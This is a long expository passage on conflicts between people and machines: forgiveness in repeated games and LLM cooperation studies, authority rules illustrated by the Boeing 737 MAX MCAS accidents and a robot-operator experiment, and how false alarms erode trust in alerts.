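A generous tit-for-tat player sometimes cooperates after a defection. Let f be the probability of this. A high f ends feuds quickly but may reward an opponent who defects on purpose. There are two temptations to rule out. An opponent who defects once gains 5 − 3 = 2 points immediately. If that opponent then cooperates, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − f, which costs the opponent 3 points. The defection does not pay if

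2 ≤ 3 × (1 − f), so f ≤ 1/3

If a generous player forgives each defection with probability f, an opponent who always defects gets 5 points with probability f and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4f. That average is no better than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as f ≤ 1/2. A stricter limit of 1/3 also applies, so the generous player can forgive one defection in three without making defection better than steady cooperation.

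At that rate, an accident disrupts an average of three rounds, and each player loses an average of half a point per disrupted round. If both players err in 1 per cent of rounds, each gets about 2.97 points per round, compared with 2.25 for ordinary tit-for-tat. The right amount of forgiveness depends on the payoffs, so one third is not a general rule for how often to accept a machine's mistakes.

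### Language models as players

Researchers can use language models to test a machine that is able to reciprocate. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models of its time play ten-round games. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points, mutual defection 5, and defecting against a cooperator 10. One simple opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result was similar when the researchers changed the labels, the cover story or the length of the game.

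This looks like a grudge, but it may also be a good strategy. Against an opponent that will keep cooperating, defection earns 10 points per round and cooperation earns 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds. When they added one sentence saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again. In earlier research, similar information also changed how people responded to a defection.

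In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models released up to early 2026 and calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected.

| Player | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat, for comparison | 100% | 33% |
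| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso suggests that forgiveness rates of 4 to 9 per cent prevent one offence from locking the players into permanent defection, which is true if the game is long enough. But at 4.5 per cent, two players who otherwise follow tit-for-tat would take about 22 rounds to recover from a single accident, and these games usually lasted ten rounds.

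The comparison with one third is only rough, however. The percentages pool several cooperation games and many opponents, some of which always defect. Forgiving those opponents is pointless, so even a sensible player would have a low average. The most advanced models also played each combination of game and opponent only once. Models do clearly differ a lot, even within one company. The overall cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, so an organisation that uses a model to negotiate should repeat its tests after every upgrade.

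Some models resume cooperating after a conflict. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each agent chose a quantity, and the two earned most together at 3.75 each. The researchers forced the opponent up to 5.625 in round 6, and the agent responded with 5. In the next round they cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75. This was a single planned disturbance, and the cut took the opponent well below its fair share. The agent might not have lowered its own quantity as much if the opponent had simply returned to 3.75.

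Memory may affect forgiveness as well. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many earlier rounds of the game the agents could see, from none to the last 80, and reports that seeing more rounds weakened their intention to cooperate. If this holds outside games, a complete record of past disputes could make an agent less cooperative.

Real errors also appear to be more frequent than the "rare" ones in the theory. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that in 7 to 21 per cent of rounds, models departed from the simple strategy they most resembled. If these departures were all accidents, two generous players would average about 2.8 points per round at the lower rate and 2.5 at the higher one. But some may be deliberate responses that the simple strategies do not capture. Software can also add errors. In the simulations in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims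 from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), if the program cannot read a model's reply, it retries once and records a defection if that fails, so a formatting error could start a feud.

All of these agents played games whose rules and payoffs they could read, and most played against programs. There is less evidence about people, and it is not encouraging. In a large preregistered online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions.

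### Why most decision aids do not retaliate

A dosing program calculates the next dose from the patient's data. It isn't penalized when a doctor overrides it, and it keeps no record of overrides unless its designers have made it learn from them. A doctor who has rejected ten recommendations gets the eleventh from the same formula as the first. The program is not responding to the rejections, though the repetition may feel like stubbornness to the doctor.

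The game therefore doesn't work as a model for most decision aids. Forgiving one error in three makes no sense when the other side isn't tempted to exploit that policy. If the program is wrong about patients with kidney disease, accepting a third of its recommendations for them would harm a third of the patients whose doses it gets wrong. The doctor needs to know whether the next case resembles the one in which the program failed.

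Only the person in such a pair can respond to the other side's behaviour. That response can still make matters worse, for example when people stop responding to alerts after too many false ones, but the machine does not amplify it. The disagreement can still escalate if others in the organisation react to what the person does. Suppose managers notice more overrides and require a written justification for each one. Doctors resent the extra work, stop reading the recommendations carefully and override more of them, and the managers add a second form. Changing the program's formula may not stop this escalation, because the managers and doctors are reacting to each other.

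Reciprocity is worth modelling when the machine's next action depends on how the person treated its last one. Negotiating agents, steering systems that stiffen when the person resists and programs that learn from overrides all work this way. A team can test for this by giving the machine the same case twice, once after accepting several of its outputs and once after rejecting several. If the output is the same both times, the machine is not reciprocating.

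### What to log

Run length is the number of consecutive decisions on which the same person and machine disagree about the same kind of matter. Long runs can occur by chance. If sessions are independent and 41 per cent go wrong, about 3 per cent of runs reach five sessions. With the persistence that Tang and colleagues measured, about 7 per cent would. In a project with a fixed rate of 62 per cent, 15 per cent would. A team should therefore compare a project with its own usual rate before treating a run of five as a sign of escalation.

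Override accuracy is the share of overrides in which the person was right. Without it, we can't interpret a rising number of overrides. Suppose a clinic's overrides increase from 50 to 100 a month. If accuracy stays at 80 per cent, the program is making more mistakes that doctors catch. If accuracy falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the number of correct overrides is still 40, and all the additional ones are wrong. To measure accuracy, someone who doesn't know which answer came from the person and which from the program should judge a random sample of cases.

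Time to resolution is hard to record because conversations often stop without showing how a dispute ended. The system can ask the person for a short closing entry that says whether they accepted the machine's answer, replaced it, passed the case on or gave up. Open cases have to count as well, so the share of disputes still open after a day, a week and a month is a better measure than the average time to close. If six of ten disputes end the same day and four are still open a month later, the average for closed cases is less than a day, but it leaves out the four disputes that matter most.

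For shared physical control, the same log should include each side's effort and the delay in its readings. Successive errors that change direction and get larger suggest that each side is correcting the other. If the position stays steady while both sides increase their effort, they probably have different targets.

To find repeated causes, the team should record where the person and the machine first diverged, along with the inputs, mode and software version at that moment. The cause is often unclear from conversations alone, so Tang and colleagues suggest adding snapshots of the project's state. They also propose running their analysis continuously on live sessions. If a cause returns after a repair, the team should reopen the old case, because a new ticket would restart the count of occurrences.

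## Deciding who prevails when both act on the same control

Designers have to decide beforehand who prevails when a person and a machine give a control conflicting inputs, because a pilot can't work that out with a motor during a climb. A log of both inputs can reveal the conflict, but not who should prevail. Designers have four main choices: the person always prevails, the machine prevails within limits, the two take turns, or the control blends both inputs.

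Letting the person always prevail is the easiest rule to remember in a crisis, and it lets people act on things sensors miss, such as a cyclist beside the lane. It fails when the override is the mistake. For example, a pilot who pulls the nose up hard to clear a hill can stall the wing, which then no longer holds the aircraft up. The rule also fails when the person lacks the strength, time or knowledge to override the machine.

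Letting the machine prevail within limits can prevent some of those mistakes. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, give the example of Airbus airliners, whose flight protection systems are meant to keep pilots from stalling the aircraft by hand. This works when engineers can define the danger precisely and measure it reliably. If the measurement is wrong, the machine overrides a pilot who is right in order to enforce a limit that the aircraft is nowhere near.

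When control is traded, only one side acts at a time. Cruise control, for example, switches off when the driver brakes. The two sides never push against each other, but at each transfer, whoever takes over may not know what state the control is in, or even that the transfer has happened.

Blending suits continuous tasks such as steering, because the driver can feel what the system is doing and give way gradually. However, averaging two sensible plans can produce a bad one. If a branch lies in the road and the driver steers left of it while the system steers right with equal force, the car goes straight into the branch.

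### When the machine deserves the last word

A machine can be very reliable and still be wrong in most disputes. Suppose a computer lowers the nose whenever a sensor indicates that the wing is about to stall. In a million flights, pilots come close to a stall on 10, and the sensor gives a false reading on another 100. The sensor works properly on 99.99 per cent of flights, but the computer is right in only 10 of the 110 cases where it acts, or 9 per cent.

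Now suppose the computer acts only if two sensors agree. If they fail independently, both fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights. The computer is correct in about 99.9 per cent of the cases where it acts, and a pilot who resists it is almost certainly making a mistake. This advantage disappears if a single cause, such as ice or a workshop that miscalibrates every sensor it repairs, can affect both sensors.

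The harm from each kind of mistake matters as well. The machine should have the last word if

m × A > (1 − m) × B

where m is the share of disputes in which the machine is right, A is the harm when a mistaken person prevails, and B is the harm when a mistaken machine prevails. With one sensor in this example, A would have to be more than ten times B. If either mistake could end in a crash, the pilot should win.

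### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX airliner a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS was meant to make the control column feel and the nose respond as they did in the previous 737. It worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps up. It relied on one sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

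The pilots' column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, so pilot and program could oppose each other through different parts of the tail. Pilots can also tilt the stabiliser themselves with thumb switches, which is called trimming and relieves the load on the column. Using the switches stopped MCAS, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot let go of them, MCAS started again and could move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees.

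The first crew to face a false reading survived. On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, warning of a stall. MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit remarked that the aircraft was diving. After 12 activations and about 3 minutes 40 seconds, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he later reconnected it, the nose dropped again, so he disconnected it and the crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

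The captain reported in the aircraft's log that the instruments' speed and altitude readings did not match and that a pressure warning light had come on. He did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches. The next crew took off from Jakarta the following morning as Lion Air flight 610, with 189 people on board.

| Local time | Flight 610 |
|---|---|
| 06:20:35 | The captain's column starts to shake; warnings of disagreement over speed and altitude follow within 40 seconds |
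| 06:22:33 | The flaps are fully up, and automatic trim lowers the nose for 10 seconds |
| 06:22:41 | The captain calls for the flaps to go out again, then trims the nose up |
| 06:25:27 | The flaps are up again and MCAS resumes |
| 06:30:54 | The first officer takes control |
| 06:31:54 | The flight recorder stops |

Barshi and colleagues count 21 successive MCAS activations before the captain handed over control. He countered them with the thumb switches, usually for several seconds at a time, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. He never told the first officer he was doing this, and the first officer was busy looking for a checklist and reading it aloud. Barshi and colleagues suggest that the captain may not have been fully conscious of what he was doing. They also point out that MCAS would not have reactivated if the flaps had stayed out.

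When the first officer took over, the stabiliser was at 5.4 units (a unit is about one degree, and lower numbers push the nose down). Over the next 50 seconds, MCAS trimmed down for a total of 23 seconds, removing about 5.7 units, while the first officer trimmed up for 10 seconds and restored about 0.6. This left the stabiliser at 0.3. He pulled harder and harder on the column, reaching 47 kilograms, though the rules allow for at most 34 in a short two-handed pull. The recording ended during a fifth activation, and everyone on board died.

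On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Its crew knew that MCAS existed because Boeing and the regulators had issued instructions after the first accident.

| Local time | Flight 302 |
|---|---|
| 08:38:44 | The left sensor begins to go wrong and soon reads 74.5 degrees, against about 15 on the right; the captain's column shakes |
| 08:39:23 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt, then disconnects after 32 seconds |
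| 08:40:00 | MCAS trims down for 9 seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 units; the captain trims up for 2 |
| 08:40:22 | MCAS trims down for about 7 seconds; the captain trims up for 9, reaching 2.3 units |
| 08:40:38 | The crew use the cutout switches |
| 08:40:43 | MCAS activates a third time, but the stabiliser doesn't move |
| 08:41:56 | The first officer reports that trimming by hand is not working |
| 08:43:11 | With the electric motor back on, the crew make two brief trim-up inputs |
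| 08:43:21 | MCAS activates a fourth time, for 5 seconds, reaching 1.0 unit |
| 08:43:44 | The recording ends |

The cutout switches worked, and the third MCAS activation had no effect. But the crew used them when the stabiliser was at 2.3 units, half its setting before MCAS began, and the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, leaving them only the hand wheel. The engines stayed close to take-off thrust and the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots. At high speed, the air pressing on the tail makes the wheel much harder to turn. Both pilots had been pulling on their columns, with an average total force of about 43 kilograms, for most of the two and a half minutes before they switched the trim motor back on. Everyone on board died.

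The warnings made the fault harder to find. From 08:41:21, the Ethiopian crew had stall and overspeed warnings at the same time. Pilots normally respond to a stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but to overspeed by reducing power. The Lion Air crew also had to deal with eight heading changes from air traffic control. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional gauge.

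Even pulling on the column gave misleading feedback. Barshi and colleagues explain that in other cases of unwanted nose-down trim, pulling back stops the stabiliser motor through a switch under the cockpit floor. Boeing had this switch disabled whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. A pilot who didn't know which program was moving the stabiliser could not predict whether pulling would stop it. This resembles the problem of hidden mode transitions in autopilots, but here the hidden mode also changed the effect of the pilot's most natural response.

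### The three-second assumption

In line with guidance from the American regulator, Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds. In that time, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees. The pilots on both Lion Air flights reacted that fast, but they pulled on the column, which did not stop the movement. On flight 610, the captain first used the trim switches after about 10 seconds, when the stabiliser had moved 2.3 degrees.

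The analysis also treated each activation as a single event that the crew would then fully correct. The original design let each activation move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 after flight tests. The stabiliser can travel about 4.2 degrees nose-down, so seven uncorrected activations would use up that range under the old limit and two under the new one. Boeing's simulator tests of the failure never ran the stabiliser to the new limit.

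Because Boeing expected crews to cope, it rated a false activation as "major", one step below "hazardous". At that rating, the rules did not require a second sensor. The assumption about pilots therefore helped justify using a single sensor, which made the emergency more likely. Such sensor failures were rare, but Boeing counted 25 activations of the shaking column on 737s in 17 years, most of them caused by angle-of-attack failures.

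### What investigators disputed

The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash blamed a combination of design assumptions, missing information about MCAS, faulty maintenance and poor coordination between the pilots. The inquiry into the Ethiopian crash was more disputed. Flightradar24 notes that the Ethiopian investigators named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause.

The United States' National Transportation Safety Board commented on a draft and published those comments itself after the final report left them out, according to NTSB (2022). In further comments a month later, NTSB (2023) says the investigation paid too little attention to human performance. Key.Aero reports that the French investigators also questioned the findings. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former member of the American board,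 says the investigation should have looked more closely at why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

That phrase is too harsh for a crew that found the correct switches within 40 seconds of the first activation. But the critics are right that blaming MCAS alone leaves out useful lessons, such as why the thrust stayed so high and why the crew switched the motor back on. None of this justifies the authority rule. Only one of the three crews on these flights kept control, and it needed more than three minutes and had a third pilot watching. The design depended on the right response within seconds but did not work for ordinary crews on a bad day, as it should have.

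### How the redesign changed the rule

After regulators around the world grounded the MAX, Boeing changed MCAS. It said in a 2019 statement that the system would now turn on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not override it with the column.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
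|---|---|---|
| Sensor comparison | Used one sensor | Both sensors must agree |
| Repeated activation | Could restart five seconds after each trim input | Activates once |
| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | A limit that the column can always override |

The 21-degree difference between the sensors would have kept MCAS from starting on flight 610. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't have to, because MCAS can safely switch off in normal flight. The other two changes protect the pilots if both sensors are wrong in the same way. Together, the changes let MCAS prevail over the pilots only within limits, whereas before it could in practice take over the aircraft.

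Boeing said that the three changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". This is plausible for the repeated dives, but a faulty sensor could still shake the captain's control column or corrupt the speed display. A crew could still have a frightening few minutes after take-off, even without a struggle for control of the tail.

### Moscow and Nagoya

In February 1991, an Interflug Airbus A310 broke off its approach to Moscow with the autopilot in go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb. The nose was rising too steeply, so the pilots pushed the column forward, but the autopilot responded by trimming the stabiliser further nose-up. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft pitched up sharply and stalled several times before the crew recovered and landed safely.

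In April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally triggered the go-around mode while landing at Nagoya. The crew kept pushing the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. When the captain abandoned the landing and added power, the nose rose sharply and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died. Airbus had recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if the pilot pushed hard on the column in this mode, but the airline had not yet installed it.

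In these cases, as in the MAX accidents, the pilots controlled the elevators while the machine controlled the more powerful stabiliser. Neither side's input cancelled the other's, so the aircraft became steadily harder to control. But the best responses would have been almost opposite. At Nagoya, the crew could have stopped pushing early in the struggle, let the autopilot fly the go-around, and then tried to land again. On the MAX, letting go would have led to a dive. Pilots can't tell from the resistance in the controls alone whether to yield to the machine or disconnect it.

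### The robot that drove home

Dehais and colleagues tested what people do when a machine acts correctly but against their current goal. Thirteen French defence staff with experience operating robots drove a ground vehicle from a closed room, using its camera. They had to find a target and check whether the messages on its two sides matched. The vehicle drove itself between waypoints, but anyone who moved the joystick took control until they released it.

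While the operator was manoeuvring near the target, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event. The robot then headed back to base whenever the operator let go of the joystick. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a written warning, the new driving mode flashed twice, and the mission display showed that the robot was returning to base. The researchers had explained this event, made each operator practise it once, and told them to let the robot go immediately.

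Nine of the 13 participants kept pulling the robot back to the target. All nine said afterwards that the robot had surprised them and that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes. Eye-tracking confirmed that none of them looked at the battery icon during the 50 seconds available. The other four looked at the icon and let the robot leave.

| During the conflict | Nine who persisted | Four who let go |
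|---|---|---|
| Looking time spent on the camera picture | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Areas of the screen looked at, out of nine | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level, beats per minute | 16.8 | 3.2 |

Dehais and colleagues interpret this as perseveration, in which a person continues with a failing response and neglects other information. They argue that strong commitment to a goal makes it hard to abandon, and that the conflict added stress, which narrowed attention. The operators' behaviour fits the first part of this account well, because they kept repeating their corrections even though a rule required them to give up the task.

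The evidence that the conflict caused the narrowing is weaker. The nine who persisted had been spending a growing share of their time looking at the camera picture since the start of the mission. They were also still driving, which requires watching the camera, while the four who let go had little left to do except look around and relax. That alone could produce much of the difference in the table. To separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of driving, the experiment would have needed a group who drove around the target for another 50 seconds with no conflict.

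The nine operators had missed the reason for the robot's behaviour, so they did not know they should abandon their goal, which is different from refusing to. To them, the robot was malfunctioning, and correcting it made sense. Before the battery event, the four who coped had scanned more of the screen and had lower heart rates. Dehais and colleagues suggest that such signs might identify people at risk in advance, but four people are too few to establish this. The rate of nine in 13 is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 91 per cent.

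The experiment is a useful contrast to the MAX when choosing an authority rule. The robot was right, but the person could always prevail, and most people used that power to make the mistake. Just locking the joystick would not have been a good solution, though. Dehais and colleagues argue that a machine gains nothing by overriding people who don't understand what it is doing. A locked-out operator might have looked for another way to stop the robot, such as switching it off far from base.

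### Force feedback

Force feedback is meant to let a person feel a disagreement before it becomes dangerous. Simulator results from Wang and colleagues weakly favour a wheel that yields to a tense driver over one that stiffens. Yielding is also the safer default, because a driver with a good reason to resist can then prevail without a struggle.

But a force shows only that something is pushing. Boeing designed MCAS partly to change how the column felt, and on flight 610 the column became very heavy but gave the first officer no indication why. At the end he pulled with about 460 newtons, more than nine times the 50 newtons that UNECE allows for overriding a car's emergency steering. Designers who use force to signal disagreement should cap it well below what a tired person can overcome, and display its source and reason.

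### A single, clear disconnect

The two Lion Air flights give the best evidence for letting pilots disconnect the automation. Both flights used the same aircraft with the same fault. On the first, the aircraft became manageable as soon as the captain cut power to the motor, and the trouble came back when he restored it. The two flights aren't a controlled comparison, because the crews differed and only one had a third pilot in the cockpit. The captain came close to one on the first flight when he restored the power with the same crew and aircraft.

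The Ethiopian flight shows that the disconnect should also stop the machine without taking away the person's own means of control, and that it should be usable before the machine has moved the control too far. Ideally, it would also return the stabiliser to its last setting before the dispute. It should respond to what people do instinctively, such as pushing or pulling hard, and work the same way whichever program is active. The machine should then stay off until someone deliberately turns it back on. The robot's joystick, by contrast, returned control to the robot each time the operator let go.

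The drawback of an easy disconnect is that people can also use it when the machine is right. In a system that has two good sensors and prevents real stalls, most disconnections during a dispute would be mistakes. It makes more sense for such a system to let the person weaken or delay the machine's action than to let one push remove the protection entirely.

### Limits on repetition

A limit on each action does little to restrain a machine that can repeat the action indefinitely. If MCAS had shut down after pilots countered it twice, it would have stopped on flight 610 soon after 06:25:27, sparing the crew 20 of the 21 activations before the handover and all those after it.

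The right number of attempts depends on how much an override reveals. Suppose pilots resist the machine 10 per cent of the time when it is right and 90 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Each resisted action then makes it nine times less likely, relative to the alternative, that the machine is right. If the odds start at 99 to 1 in the machine's favour, they fall as follows:

| Times resisted | Odds that the machine is right | Probability |
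|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.14 to 1 | 12% |

On these figures, the machine should stop after the third override. However, the calculation treats each override as a fresh judgment. The nine robot operators corrected the robot because of a single misunderstanding, so ten corrections from one of them gave hardly any more information than the first. Repeated resistance is better evidence when something has changed between overrides, such as the person reading an explanation or a second person taking over. A machine that stops after a few attempts should also announce this, because the person may otherwise keep relying on its protection.

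### Removing the display

New alarms may not help people who have already missed the existing ones. Dehais and colleagues therefore propose briefly replacing the information the person is concentrating on with an explicit message about the conflict. For the robot, a message such as "Battery low, returning to base" would replace the camera picture. They report that earlier work found such countermeasures effective with light aircraft pilots and commercial pilots who were persevering. They did not test the method in the robot experiment, but the eye-tracking supports putting the message in place of the camera picture, because the nine operators were looking there 95 per cent of the time.

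Covering a person's view with a message may hide something they need. A driver who loses sight of the road for even a second could crash, so in most vehicles the message should cover only part of the view. The message must also be correct. On the 737 MAX, a program that relied on the faulty sensor might have covered the captain's instruments with a false stall warning and made him even less likely to find the fault. Designers should use this remedy only when the message is based on data independent of the dispute, and should let the person restore the display immediately.

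### Training with unpredictable surprises

Training often fails when people practise the right response but don't recognise when to use it. The robot operators had practised the low-battery event shortly before they missed it, and eight of the nine pilots who met the unwanted climb in Pizziol and colleagues' experiment had the same difficulty. Boeing relied on a procedure for unwanted trim that 737 pilots had learned on earlier models, but did not repeat it in MAX training. The procedure describes a stabiliser that moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped when the pilot trimmed.

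Surprise training would vary the type and timing of the failure without announcing either. It should include false warnings that compete with the real fault, as on flight 610, and sessions where nothing goes wrong, so that trainees don't just wait for trouble. It should also mix disputes in which the machine is wrong with others in which it is right, because pilots might learn to disconnect it whenever the controls resist if they practised only the MAX fault, or to let go if they practised only the Nagoya case. In handover exercises, the pilot giving up control should have to say what they have been doing to keep the aircraft level, because the Lion Air captain's silence left his first officer to discover it alone.

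To test whether such training works, an airline could give one group of pilots the usual predictable exercises and another group unpredictable ones, then present both with a failure that neither has practised. It should record how long pilots take to notice the conflict, whether they choose correctly between yielding and disconnecting, and the aircraft's state when they do. The test needs more pilots than simulator studies often have. If half the pilots succeeded after the usual training and 80 per cent after the unpredictable training, the airline would need about 39 pilots in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

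## Setting alerts that people will keep heeding

Pilots learn in surprise training that a warning can be false, while people who receive alerts all day learn this on the job, about the particular system they use. Unlike one-off advice, alerts come repeatedly from the same source, so each false alarm can affect how people respond to the next alert.

Designers want to miss as few events as possible, so they may set a low threshold, which can make most alerts false. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can reduce trust, and people then respond more slowly or less often. Eventually they may ignore an alert about a real event. If the organisation reacts by adding another alert, staff get even more false alarms and are more likely to miss the next event.

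The loop continues partly because administrators and clinicians define success differently. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or react to safety events. By that standard, a new alert added after an accident can succeed even if nobody reads it. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve patients' outcomes.

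### One event in a hundred cases

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 cases, and 1 per cent of them involve a dangerous event. One alert system detects 95 per cent of these events and goes off in 5 per cent of ordinary cases. A more sensitive system detects 99 per cent and goes off in 10 per cent of ordinary cases.

| | 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 99% detection, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
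| True alerts | 95 | 99 |
| False alerts | 495 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 16% | 9% |
| Events acted on, if people respond to the same share of alerts | 15 | 9 |

Most alerts are false in both systems because ordinary cases outnumber events by 99 to 1. The last row assumes probability matching, meaning that people respond to 16 per cent of alerts if 16 per cent are true. Under this assumption, people act on fewer events when they use the more sensitive system.

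The comparison does not depend on exact matching. The second system detects only about 4 per cent more events than the first (99 against 95), so a drop in the response rate from 50 to 48 per cent would cancel the gain.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Early experiments supported probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the other 10 per cent responded to every alarm or to none.

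Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found a more complicated pattern. Students did arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant. In every condition, the system detected 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers raised the share of alarms that were true from 10 to 90 per cent by increasing the share of containers that were faulty from about 5 to 82 per cent.

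In the first experiment, the 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. When 10 per cent of alarms were true, students eventually responded to about 16 per cent of them on average, which roughly matched the share of true alarms, but individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of them, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. On a real ward, the response to an alert might therefore depend mostly on who was on duty.

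Matching is also a poor strategy when nobody can check whether an alarm is true. If 10 per cent of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, ignoring every alarm is right 90 per cent of the time. Responding to a random 10 per cent is right only 82 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If a missed event is much worse than a false alarm, people should respond to every alarm. Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders in such cases and point out that airline crews have them for collision-avoidance warnings.

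Response rates don't always follow a warning's reliability. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students adjusted only partly to how valid a warning was, and kept responding to warnings that carried no information. By contrast, in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants watching road scenes ignored the warnings at both levels of reliability in an experiment that included false alarms. A team can therefore use probability matching to anticipate how users might respond, but should measure its own users' responses before relying on it.

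Giving people a way to check alarms can greatly change the result. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could inspect a container, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. They checked most alarms even when 90 per cent were false, and made the right decision in 98 per cent of those cases. But they did less of their other work, completing an average of 61 orders when at most half the alarms were true, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

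Increasing the checking time to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding a third task did. With the third task and 10 per cent of alarms true, 3 of 12 students ignored more than 90 per cent of all alarms. Workload therefore seems to matter more than the effort of a single check. However, these were short sessions with students, and months of false alarms might have a stronger effect.

If hospital staff checked every alert in the opening example, the more sensitive system would find 99 events instead of 95, but at eight seconds per check, it would require 145 minutes of checking instead of 79. The choice then depends on whether staff have another hour, and whether the information beside each alert is good enough for them to tell in eight seconds if the alert is real.

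### False alarms and misses

Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means feeling safe to do nothing when no alert sounds. Meyer proposed the distinction after his 2001 experiment and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. A nurse who has learned that most alerts are false still has no reason to watch the monitor between alerts if it never misses an event.

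Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect alarm, and the rest had one of two alarms that were each right in 60 per cent of trials. One gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, while the other missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms.

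| | No aid | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Detection score (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a failure (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the alarm that missed failures did sound, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. Students who had experienced false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

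False alarms also reduced reliance. Students whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed a failure followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect alarm, even before any alert had sounded, presumably because they were watching the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. But this alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so students may also have looked at the gauge to prepare for the next alert.

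The experiment supports the claim that false alarms do more harm than misses on the task the alarm is meant to help with. The evidence is weaker for the joystick task, where the two faulty alarms did not differ significantly, and each group had only about eight students. Manzey and colleagues saw no effect of false alarms on reliance, though they had not designed their experiments to look for one.

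They did find that a few misses can lead people to check much more often when they are able to. Students almost never inspected a container after a green light when 98 per cent of green lights were correct. When 93 per cent were correct, they inspected about 40 per cent of these containers, but only about 9 per cent if they had a third task to do. In the hospital example, silence is correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time with either system, so greater sensitivity would give staff little reason to check less.

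### What an override means

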